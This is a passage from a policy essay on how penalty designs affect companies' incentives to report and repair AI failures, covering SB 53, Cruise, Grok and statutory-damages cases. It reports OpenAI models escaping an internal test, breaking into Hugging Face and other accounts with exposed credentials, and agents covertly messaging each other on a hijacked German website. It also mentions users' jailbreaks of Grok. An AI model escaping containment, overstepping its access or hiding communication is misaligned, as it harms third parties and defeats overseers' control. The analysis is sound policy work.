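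The penalties for not reporting an incident are small compared with what a company might save by staying silent. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for an unreported incident. If the chance of paying it is one in four, the penalty adds at most $250,000 to the expected cost of staying silent, while the deployer in the model saves $4.5 million.

Elsewhere, most laws and guidelines have no such penalty. Schwab and colleagues examined AI rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report. Three, all in EU law, carry fines. Two Brazilian provisions allow corrective orders, and one in India removes an online platform's legal protection for what its users post. Only three of the 27 combine a fixed deadline with a consequence.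 These counts give binding regulations and voluntary guidance equal weight, and they don't measure how many companies report.

The same survey suggests that few governments have planned how to learn of failures by other means. Of 127 provisions that prohibit some use or behavior of AI, 56% do not mention how anyone would detect a breach. The rest most often rely on the regulated company to monitor itself.

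India is the only jurisdiction in the survey that deliberately left out penalties. Its guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents, with no penalty for reporting one, and a separate financial-sector framework recommends a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, this sets r, the penalty for a self-reported violation, at zero. Companies would then have little reason to hide faults. But if reporting also protected them from every other penalty, they would have little incentive to prevent faults in the first place.

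Aviation offers a way to limit that protection. NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules, collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others and removes their names. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, recommends a voluntary database on this model, along with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. That division seems sensible because authorities most need honest reports of near misses and small faults, which they would rarely penalize anyway. A company that has seriously hurt people should not be able to escape a penalty by reporting the harm.

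A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for faults. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a company has a reason to skip risk assessments or do them badly if it must report only what they find and the law sets no minimum standard for them. They suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports. They would also accept a brief first notice during an emergency and a full account later, so that reporting does not delay the repair.

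### Cruise's incomplete account

A company can also report a failure and leave out the worst part. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met with regulators the next day, and its staff did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had meant to show the full video instead of describing the dragging, but that connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive them. But Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to the National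 Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator.

The omission mattered for other people's safety because every Cruise taxi had the same software. Cars with the fault stayed on the road for more than three weeks after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to a collision.

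The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, calculated its penalty by the day. It counted 15 days in which Cruise withheld information, ending on October 19, when the company gave it the full video. At the legal maximum of $100,000 a day, Cruise would have owed $1.5 million. Cruise offered $75,000, and in June 2024 the commission approved $112,500, or $7,500 a day. NHTSA separately collected $1.5 million for the incomplete reports. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

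These penalties total about $2.1 million. Under California's calculation, each day of silence cost Cruise $7,500, which is unlikely to change the behavior of a company that was losing billions of dollars a year. Losing its permits was far more expensive. But the threat of losing a permit can also discourage a company from reporting a failure if it expects an honest report to end its service. The Department of Motor Vehicles cited both unsafe cars and misleading information when it suspended Cruise, so it is unclear whether a full account on October 3 would have saved the permits.

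### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

Cruise knew within hours that its car was involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and that company announced the break-in before OpenAI did.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked its systems. It had stopped the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent had been running on OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test. OpenAI wrote that its own security team had noticed unusual activity, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had shut the attack down days before OpenAI connected it to its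 testing.

The state official responsible for SB 53 reports told a hearing in August that the July incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They think the July incident might meet some of these conditions but probably not all. New York's law and a similar Illinois bill use the same definition.

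A developer may have to investigate an incident thoroughly before it can tell whether the incident shows a higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object to making a higher risk a legal condition for reporting, because reports should help the government find out whether the risk is higher. They would require a report whenever an incident is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or shows that safeguards failed.

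OpenAI therefore disclosed the incident although California law did not clearly require it to. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack and had already complained to law enforcement, so OpenAI could reasonably have expected someone to identify its models. Kaplow and Shavell's theory predicts disclosure here, because a high chance of discovery raises the expected penalty for staying silent. OpenAI may also have wanted to help Hugging Face and warn others, as its statement suggests. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

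A week after its first statement, OpenAI reported that its investigation had also found that its models used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. If the penalty had grown with each affected company or account, each of these findings could have increased it.

OpenAI was less open about another incident, in which its agents took over a little-used German programming website in the spring and posted messages to each other there. OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks before it became public on September 4, according to Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Some employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. OpenAI denied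 that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI viewed the site, and independent researchers inferred that staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. If they were right, OpenAI made a quiet repair like the one in the model.

OpenAI reported the German incident to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's reporting duty. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* quotes a spokesperson who confirmed this on September 7 but would not say when the report had arrived. Two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI after the July attack whether there had been similar incidents, and one of them said the company refused to answer. The contrast suggests that a legal duty can lead companies to report incidents that they would not disclose on request. The evidence would be stronger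 if OpenAI's report had clearly reached the Commission before the press found out.

The public may still learn very little from a report to an authority. According to CalMatters (2025), California exempts SB 53 reports from public records requests and will publish its first summary in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage candor, as with the FCC's outage reports. But users cannot protect themselves from a fault they have not heard about, so an authority that promises confidentiality needs some way to warn them.

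Even a company that discloses a failure can limit what others learn about how long it lasted. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the July incident, but only for the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. An authority that penalized each day of a failure would need to know when the company first had reason to act and what it did next. It could not rely on the company to volunteer those facts, because an earlier start date would increase the penalty.

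## Grok's image editor under several penalty structures

OpenAI controlled much of what outsiders learned about its July incident. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lacked that control when its chatbot Grok began editing photographs to undress people, because users posted the results on X, Musk's social network. Authorities in several countries learned of the problem within days. Over the next eleven months, xAI and X faced a daily penalty, a penalty for each use, and claims for a penalty per violation, all for the same product.

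### From launch to the first restrictions

On or around December 29, 2025, Musk announced that X users could ask Grok to edit images posted on the platform. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, later estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the eleven days from December 29 to January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. That is roughly 273,000 sexualized images a day, or three every second. The Amsterdam District Court (2026) cites this estimate in a judgment that also describes how the companies responded.

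X and xAI restricted Grok in steps. Their lawyers say that xAI strengthened its safeguards against sexualized images of children around January 4. Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. On January 9, the companies limited image generation to paying users. On January 14, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. On January 16, the Guardian reported that Grok could still turn photographs of fully clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and post the videos on X. The lawyers say that the restrictions on images of real people applied worldwide by January 20.

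It is clear when the harm began but not when it ended. A court could find that the companies contained it on January 9, 14 or 20, or that they had still not contained it on March 9, when a Dutch charity got Grok to undress a man in a photograph. A penalty running from launch would therefore cover 11, 16, 22 or at least 70 days.

The restriction to paying users is an example of partial containment, since it presumably reduced the number of images without ending the harm. The companies' lawyers say it also ended anonymous use. Virginia's attorney general later argued that the change did not stop the images and "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

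The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, so X had a legal duty to look for such risks before launch. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item." Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents Vergnolle cites. A duty to assess risks does little to speed up detection if the company can leave its riskiest feature out of the assessment.

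Ofcom opened an investigation of X on January 12, and the European Commission opened one on January 26. Neither had produced a fine by early December. Ofcom decided in February that its investigation could not cover xAI itself, and in October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one. On December 3, in the week that a new EU ban on nudification tools took effect, Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome of the Commission's case.

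The table compares the penalties whose amounts are clearest. The figure for Ofcom's maximum penalty comes from *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, a summary by the law firm RPC.

| Source of penalty | What it counts | Amount | When it began, in days after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | The breach as a whole | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | Already in force |
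| Amsterdam order | Each day or part of a day | €100,000 for each of three defendants, up to €10 million each | 87 |
| Minnesota law | Each unlawful access, download or use | Up to $500,000 | 215 |
| Virginia lawsuit | Each willful violation | $2,500 | 329 (date of filing) |

### The Amsterdam order

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, wrote to the companies on February 4, 2026, demanding that they stop Grok from producing these images. They did not reply until March 6, after Offlimits had sued. The court ruled on March 26, five weeks after Offlimits applied for a hearing.

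The order bars xAI from generating or distributing images that undress residents of the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing or offering in the Netherlands sexual images that qualify as child pornography under Dutch law. It also bars X Corp. and its Irish affiliate, which runs the platform in Europe, from offering Grok on X while xAI is in breach. For X Corp., which does not serve Dutch users, this restriction applies only when xAI breaches the ban on undressing Dutch residents.

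Each company must also confirm in writing to Offlimits that it has complied, and explain how. A company that breaches its part of the order, including the duty to send this confirmation, owes €100,000 for each day or part of a day, up to €10 million. Together, the three could owe up to €30 million. Because this is a periodic penalty payment, it doesn't cover images that Grok produced before the ruling. But the order took effect immediately, whereas the Dutch order against Meta had allowed two weeks.

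The separate penalties for the X companies are useful because they give a deployer a reason to roll back a faulty system that another company controls. If Grok starts undressing Dutch residents in images again, all three companies can owe money, for a total of €300,000 a day. The X companies can stop their own penalties by removing Grok from the platform, even if xAI does not repair it.

As with phone outages, a company facing a daily rate saves nothing by stopping the harm earlier in the day. It owes the full €100,000 whether a breach ends at noon or just before midnight. At January's pace, Grok would produce about 136,000 images in those twelve hours. An hourly rate would suit a system that can do this much harm in half a day.

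The order also makes no allowance for occasional failures. The companies told the court that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance, but a single unlawful image triggers a full day's payment. A better filter would save them money only if it stopped every unlawful image on at least some days. They could be surer of owing nothing if they switched off the editing of people altogether in the Netherlands. Losing that feature may be reasonable if it prevents sexual images of children, but a court could not sensibly apply so strict a rule to most chatbot errors.

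### Why the judge imposed a daily payment

The companies said they shared Offlimits' aims and had already taken effective measures, but the judge, E.A. Messer, was not convinced. The companies' claim that Grok could not generate child sexual abuse material was inconsistent with their statement that full compliance was technically impossible. The measures they described covered Grok on X and on its website, but apparently not the separate Grok app.

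Offlimits' evidence also undermined the companies' assurances. On March 6 their lawyers had "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed users to create intimate images of real people without consent. Three days later, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing. Grok made the video without checking whether he had agreed. The companies replied that Grok on X had refused when they repeated Offlimits' prompts. Messer held that this did not remove the doubt.

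The companies had not tested prompts that gave a child's age, because the law forbids it. Messer treated this as a reason to distrust their claim that such images were impossible. The ban also creates a problem for any penalty that depends on a company's own monitoring. A company cannot safely be required to prove that its filter works if testing it might be a crime, so legislators may need to authorize someone to do the testing.

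The companies also argued that users generate the images, with Grok as their tool. Messer answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images. A court can order xAI to prevent them whether or not it is also liable for each image.

Messer added the payments mainly because of how the companies had behaved. They had responded to Offlimits late, then denied any problem, although the facts and their own statements gave cause for concern. Messer also said the companies would owe nothing if the images really were impossible to make, as they claimed.

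It is unclear whether they have owed anything since. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026), a legal summary published after the ruling, mentions neither a payment nor an appeal, and no later public report appears to settle either question. A defendant in breach every day from March 26 would have reached its €10 million cap on July 3.

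Offlimits would receive the payments, which gives it a reason to keep testing Grok. This could make detection much more likely than if the court had left testing to a busy regulator. A tester would need only one unlawful image a day to support a claim. However, the companies could argue that an image of a volunteer does not breach an order about people who have not consented. Messer treated the March video as a probable breach of privacy law because Grok had not checked for consent, but that finding was provisional and came before the order.

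### Minnesota's penalty for each use

Minnesota's penalty applies per use rather than per day. The Minnesota Legislature's *An act relating to commerce; prohibiting access to nudification technology* forbids the owner of an app, website or other service to let people use it to "nudify" images, which means altering or generating a realistic image of an identifiable person to show an intimate part that the original did not show. The law exempts tools that require the user to have substantial technical or artistic skill. The state can seek up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use."

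These three words could produce very different totals. Suppose someone downloads an app, opens it five times to nudify photographs and makes 20 images. A court that counted everything would find 26 violations, with a maximum penalty of $13 million. The maximum would be $10 million if the court counted only the images and $500,000 if it counted only the download. People in the images can also sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages, so private claims grow with the number of victims.

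The provider is liable even if it did not know about the use or tried to prevent it, and even if the person in the image agreed (MPR News, *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini*, 2026). Texas chose a narrower rule in 2025, under which a website or app owner is liable only if it knew that the person had not consented or failed to remove the image promptly when told. This gives a company a clear reason to respond to complaints, but little reason to look for images that nobody has complained about.

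xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before Minnesota's law took effect. It accepted that the state may ban the distribution of AI-generated nude images of real people without their consent. Its objection was that the law goes much further, according to Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech*. The company complained that the law covers consensual images and body parts that people routinely show in public, and has no safe harbor for companies that try in good faith to prevent misuse. It also attacked the size of the penalties. If users created 100,000 prohibited images, xAI's lawyers said, a company could owe "an eye-popping $50 billion dollars," as the Washington Examiner's *Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over nation’s first AI ‘nudification’ law* reports.

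The $50 billion is a maximum, and a court could impose far less. Judges in the pollution cases imposed between about 4% and 29% of the legal maximum. But even 1% of $50 billion is $500 million, so a judge would need to go far below that range to reach a moderate total.

The good-faith objection is stronger as a point about fairness than about incentives. A per-use penalty gives a provider a strong reason to build filters even without a safe harbor, but the provider could still owe an enormous sum for the images that get through. Even a one-in-1,000 chance of paying the maximum for an image makes the expected penalty $500, surely more than xAI earns from making it. A company in that position might drop a mostly harmless feature because it cannot make the filter perfect.

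The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that xAI was challenging the whole law before the state had enforced it. The office argued that xAI had effectively conceded that much of the law was constitutional, and had not shown that the law's invalid uses outweighed its valid ones. If the courts accept this argument, they may not rule on whether a $50 billion penalty is excessive until the state seeks an actual penalty.

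### The September ruling and the appeal

Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on July 31 and again on September 4. To win a suspension, xAI had to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm while the case continued. Frank found that a company that really feared such harm would not have waited almost three months after the law passed to sue (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest favored the state "steeply." He left the free speech question open, calling the constitutional issues complex (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*).

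xAI appealed the same day. The appeals court has since put the ban on hold, as CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports. For now, an additional image costs xAI nothing under the Minnesota law, unless the state later wins and can seek penalties for images that users made during the pause.

According to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), xAI told the court that it had already disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added restrictions there to Grok Imagine, its image tool. xAI also reported that moderation of image-editing prompts from the state had risen by more than 10%.

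The Minnesota changes are the best evidence in the Grok case that a penalty affected the product. They applied only to that state and came when its law took effect, and xAI had told the court that it would suspend features there because it feared fines. Publicity about Grok was worldwide and had peaked months earlier, so it cannot easily explain a change in Minnesota alone.

However, xAI reported the changes in a lawsuit where it needed to show that the law was hurting it. The 10% figure does not show how many unlawful images the company prevented, and some of the extra moderation may have blocked lawful edits. xAI had also known the law's effective date since May. Like Meta in the Netherlands, it seems to have timed its changes to the start of the penalty.

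The changes are also hard to reconcile with what the companies told the Amsterdam court. If worldwide safeguards had stopped Grok from undressing real people since January 20, xAI should have had little left to disable in August. xAI argues that Minnesota's law covers images its own rules allow, which may be part of the explanation. But the episode suggests xAI could restrict Grok by location fairly quickly once the cost of not doing so was high enough. In January, it had said it would block certain edits wherever they were illegal.

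### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 2026, nearly eleven months after launch. The defendants include X, xAI (now called SpaceX Super Intelligence) and X's parent company, SpaceX. The states filed separate but coordinated cases, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026).

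Both rely on general consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users and told Grok in its system prompt to "assume good intent." It also says they misled the public in January about how well their new restrictions worked and were slow to block "jailbreaks," prompts that users shared to get around the limits. xAI responded that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when people misused the tool and that it reports offenders to the police.

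Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation and will try to prove the number of violations at trial. As with the state suits against OpenAI, the total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. The companies would owe $5,000 if the court counts misleading statements and finds two, but $2.5 billion if it counts each person they misled and finds a million Virginians. Neither method directly measures how many images Grok produced, because the alleged offense includes deceiving consumers about the safeguards.

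The willfulness requirement could still give a company a reason to respond quickly. A company can more plausibly deny intending the images from the first day than those it allowed after weeks of complaints. So if the court counted images, each day of delay after the outcry could add more to the penalty than each day before it.

The states also want the companies to give up what they gained. Oregon is asking for any profits from the tool (Nanguneri, 2026, *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X*). Subscription payments after January 9 might be fairly easy to trace, but Virginia says the companies' aim was to bring tens of millions of new users to Grok, and a court would find those users much harder to value. Taking back only the gain would also be a weak deterrent, for the same reason as in the ExxonMobil case.

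### The price of an image

The January estimate was 3 million images over eleven days, or roughly 273,000 a day. If the Dutch order had applied from launch and all the images had been unlawful under it, each defendant would have owed €100,000 a day, or about €0.37 per image. The three companies together would have owed €3.3 million over the eleven days. For the same 3 million images, Minnesota's maximum would be $1.5 trillion, and Virginia's rate would give $7.5 billion if each image were a willful violation.

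The gap depends on how many images there are, because the Dutch payment per image rises as the number falls.

| Unlawful images per day | Dutch payment per image, per defendant | Minnesota's maximum per day |
|---|---|---|
| 273,000 | €0.37 | $136 billion |
| 2,730 | €37 | $1.4 billion |
| 10 | €10,000 | $5 million |
| 1 | €100,000 | $500,000 |

A filter that stopped 99% of the images would move xAI from the top row to the next one. That would save the company nothing under the Dutch order and about $135 billion a day under Minnesota's maximum. Under Minnesota's law, every reduction in images lowers the penalty, but the rate is so high that the first few thousand images could already cost more than xAI could pay. After that point, the threat of further penalties has little effect.

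Because the 3 million images came from users around the world, these totals make the Dutch payment per image look too small and Minnesota's maximum too large. If 0.5% of the images depicted Dutch residents, the Dutch payment would be about €73 per image. If 0.1% came from uses that Minnesota's law covers, the state's maximum would fall to $1.5 billion. Some sexualized images would not count in Minnesota, since the law requires a realistic depiction of an intimate part of an identifiable person. How many would count depends partly on the definition that xAI calls too broad.

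### Publicity and parallel investigations

The companies made their largest known changes in January, before the Dutch order or the Minnesota law existed. That month, a group of state attorneys general wrote that xAI's measures appeared to have reduced the volume of images, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. The per-day and per-use penalties cannot explain this reduction.

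The companies faced too many pressures at once for us to identify which one led them to restrict Grok. They limited it to paying users on the day Ofcom's deadline expired, which makes Ofcom's inquiry a plausible cause. But Malaysia and Indonesia also announced temporary bans that month, and newspapers around the world were reporting on the images, coverage that advertisers and app stores could see. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) describes another demand, made on January 16 by a state that had opened its own investigation days earlier. The companies may also have acted because they were appalled by the images, as they claimed publicly.

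The available figures do not show how well any restriction worked. The 3 million estimate ends on January 8, the day before the first major restriction. Without a similar estimate for later months, nobody can say whether the volume fell by half or by 99%, or whether it fell again after March 26 or August 1. Tests by the Guardian and Offlimits showed that some images could still be made, but not how many other people were making them.

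The case is also unusual because the harm was visible. Anyone on X could see the images, and researchers could count them without xAI's help. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in private conversations leaves no public record, so its deployer could expect to be much less likely to pay a penalty, even at the same rates.

Minnesota offers the best chance of a fair test. Researchers could send Grok the same editing requests from Minnesota and from neighboring Wisconsin, using photographs of volunteers, and compare how often it complied. If xAI removed its Minnesota restrictions after the appeals court paused the law, that would be good evidence that the threatened penalty had kept them in place. If xAI kept them, the restrictions may have cost it less than it suggested in its lawsuit.

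## Limits on how large the total can grow

If every sexualized image that Grok made in early January 2026 had counted as an unlawful use in Minnesota, the maximum penalty would have exceeded what any company could pay. A court would be unlikely to impose it, and a company already facing ruin has little reason to fear a larger total. Other penalties are so small that a large company can ignore them. American courts have dealt with excessively large totals mainly in cases about fingerprint scans and phone calls.

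### A violation for every scan

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if those are higher (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/20*). The money goes to the people affected, but they don't have to prove a loss, so the damages work much like a per-interaction penalty.

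White Castle, a hamburger chain, allegedly had workers scan their fingerprints to use its computers and see their pay records, without getting the consent that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that a company in this position breaks the law at every scan, rather than once per worker. White Castle estimated that it could owe up to $17 billion under this reading (Jaworski and Herman, *Each Scan an Accrual*, 2023).

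The disagreement resembles the one over power plants built without permits. The act forbids a company to collect biometric data "unless it first" gets consent. White Castle argued that "first" referred only to the initial scan. The majority read the word as describing when the company must get consent, so every later scan without it was a new violation. The Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's *2023 Case Report* (2023) explains the dissent's reply that people lose control of their biometric data only the first time a company takes it. The majority's reading gives a company that has been scanning without consent a reason to get it, while under the dissent's reading, a company that has already scanned all its workers owes nothing more for continuing to scan them.

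White Castle settled in 2024 for $9,394,440, or $968 for each of about 9,705 workers before legal fees, according to *Plaintiff’s Unopposed Motion for and Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Approval* (2024). The total was less than 0.06% of the company's $17 billion estimate, and the amount per worker was close to the $1,000 that each could have claimed for one negligent violation.

The majority had suggested that the legislature reconsider how the act sets damages, and an amendment took effect in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and the person is entitled to "at most, one recovery." A similar rule covers repeated disclosures to the same recipient.

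Courts then had to decide whether the amendment applied to lawsuits already under way. Federal trial judges had unanimously held that it did not, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). In *Clay v. Union Pacific*, decided in April 2026, the Seventh Circuit reversed three of their decisions. One plaintiff, Reginald Clay, alleged about 1,500 scans, which would have been worth $7.5 million at $5,000 each (Duane Morris, *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*). After the ruling, he could recover $5,000 for all of them together, unless his actual losses were higher. The Seventh Circuit was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would read a state law (Hutchinson, *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*), so the state court could still disagree.

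The amendment made the totals manageable by removing most of the penalty for each further violation. An employer that has scanned its whole workforce once now owes more only when it hires someone, changes its method or shares the data with a new recipient. The same rule would work poorly for a chatbot. Suppose a fault in a companion chatbot reaches all 50,000 of its regular users in the first week. With only one recovery allowed per person, the operator would owe nothing more for giving the same people harmful advice for another six months.

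### $925 million for phone calls

The federal robocall law has no such limit. In 2019, a jury found that ViSalus, a marketing company, had made 1,850,440 unlawful automated calls. The law sets minimum damages of $500 per call, so the trial court put the total at $925,220,000. Two months after the verdict, the FCC retroactively excused ViSalus from one of its consent rules for calls made before October 2015. The waiver did not help ViSalus, because the company had chosen not to argue at trial that the people it called had consented.

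On appeal, ViSalus accepted that $500 was a lawful amount for one call but argued that the total violated its right to due process. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), the Ninth Circuit agreed that a total can be unconstitutional even if the amount per violation is not. It took its test from a 1919 Supreme Court case, *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams*. Under that test, statutory damages violate due process only if they are "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable." In *Williams*, the Supreme Court upheld damages of $75 against a railroad that had overcharged a passenger by 66 cents.

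The Ninth Circuit told the trial court to consider seven factors: the amount awarded to each plaintiff, the total award, the nature and persistence of the violations, the defendant's culpability, awards in similar cases, whether the violations were technical or substantive, and the circumstances of the case. Persistence and culpability could both matter to an AI deployer, because one that rolled back its system within a day of finding a fault would have a better case for a reduction than one that kept it running. But the court stressed that a total would fail the test "only very rarely," because legislatures can set a cap when they want one. It cited a debt-collection law that limits class-action damages to $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth.

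Courts disagree about whether to consider the total award. In *Golan v. FreeEats.com* (2019), the Eighth Circuit approved cutting a robocall award from about $1.6 billion to $32 million, or $10 a call. Other appeals courts have suggested that only the amount per violation matters, according to the Congressional Research Service.

In February 2024, the trial court in the ViSalus case avoided deciding whether the total was unconstitutionally large. It ordered the parties to process claims first, and said the total would probably raise no constitutional concern if 15% or fewer of the class members claimed their money. Klotz (2024), in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, objects that the court did not explain why $139 million, the total at 15%, would be acceptable. Klotz, a defense lawyer, argues that courts should answer the constitutional question early because companies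 facing such totals are under great pressure to settle.

A constitutional limit can also remove the penalty for further violations once the total reaches that limit. If ViSalus had known that no court would award more than $139 million, it could have expected to owe nothing more for the 1.57 million calls it made after about the first 278,000.

### Daily fines and the Excessive Fines Clause

Penalties that go to a government face a different limit, the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that this clause does not cover damages in lawsuits between private parties, which is why ViSalus relied on due process. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Court held that a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offense, and that the government therefore could not keep all of the $357,144 that a traveler failed to report when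 leaving the country. Since 2019 the clause has also bound states and local governments, as Ozanne's *Supreme Court Strikes Blow Against States That Raise Revenue by Hefty Fines* (2019) explains. The Court has never decided whether the clause protects corporations.

It is unclear how to apply this test to a small fine that grows every day. Lantana, a town in Florida, fined Sandy Martinez $250 a day for the way her family parked on her own property. She fixed the problem promptly and left a voicemail asking for an inspection, but nobody came, according to Reason's *Florida Woman Fined $165,000 for Trivial Code Violations* (2025). By the time the town recognized that she had complied, she owed $101,750 for 407 days. Fines for other violations brought her total to about $165,000.

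A Florida appeals court held that Martinez's fines were not grossly disproportionate, reasoning that the total came from how long the violations had lasted (Black Enterprise). It relied on an earlier case in which a Fort Lauderdale couple accumulated $700,000 in daily fines over 14 years on a home worth $200,000, as Atlanta Black Star's *Florida Woman Must Pay Town $165,000 in Fines for Parking Improperly* (2026) reports. The Florida Supreme Court declined to hear Martinez's case in December 2025, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), the nonprofit law firm that represented her.

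In 2019, the Colorado Supreme Court held that the Excessive Fines Clause protects corporations. Dami Hospitality had gone years without workers' compensation insurance, and the court said the question was whether each day's fine of $250 to $500 was proportional to the harm or risk from that day.

By this reasoning, a daily penalty that is fair on the first day does not become excessive through delay alone. Daily penalties for AI failures would then be fairly safe from constitutional challenge if the daily rate bears some relation to the daily harm. But the reasoning is fair only if the defendant can stop the penalty from growing. Most of Martinez's parking fine seems to have built up after she had moved the cars. If the fine had paused when she reported moving them, an inspector could have taken a year to visit without increasing what she owed.

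### Fines that double

A penalty can also grow faster than the number of days. The best-known example comes from Yonkers, New York, where federal judge Leonard Sand had found that the city intentionally segregated its housing. In January 1988 the city agreed to a plan for new subsidized housing, but its council then refused to pass the necessary ordinance. Sand held the city in contempt that August and fined it $100 for the first day, doubling the fine each day after that. Like a periodic penalty payment, the fine punished only disobedience to an order.

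On day *n*, the fine was $100 × 2ⁿ⁻¹, and the total so far was $100 × (2ⁿ − 1).

| Day | Fine for that day | Total without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 7 | $6,400 | $12,700 |
| 14 | $819,200 | $1.6 million |
| 21 | $105 million | $210 million |
| 30 | $54 billion | $107 billion |

The city's annual budget was a few hundred million dollars, so the fine would have exceeded it in about three weeks. An appeals court limited the fine to $1 million a day. With that limit, thirty days would have cost about $17.6 million instead of $107 billion.

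The council passed the ordinance on September 9, when the daily fine was approaching $1 million, according to the Supreme Court's *Spallone v. United States* (1990). The fines had been suspended for part of August. Sand had also threatened individual council members with fines and jail, but the Supreme Court had put those sanctions on hold on September 1, which suggests the fines on the city were enough. The city was also preparing to lay off many of its workers, so the pressure came partly from the cuts needed to pay the fines.

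A daily fine that doubles works badly for AI faults if it starts as low as the Yonkers schedule. The first eight days of that schedule total $25,500, much less than the $280,000 the deployer in the earlier example saves by patching instead of rolling back. A deployer that starts its patch on the first day would therefore ignore the fine, even though a chatbot can do most of its damage in that week. Starting at $50,000 would fix this, but the fine would then pass $1 million a day on the sixth day and $800 million a day on the fifteenth.

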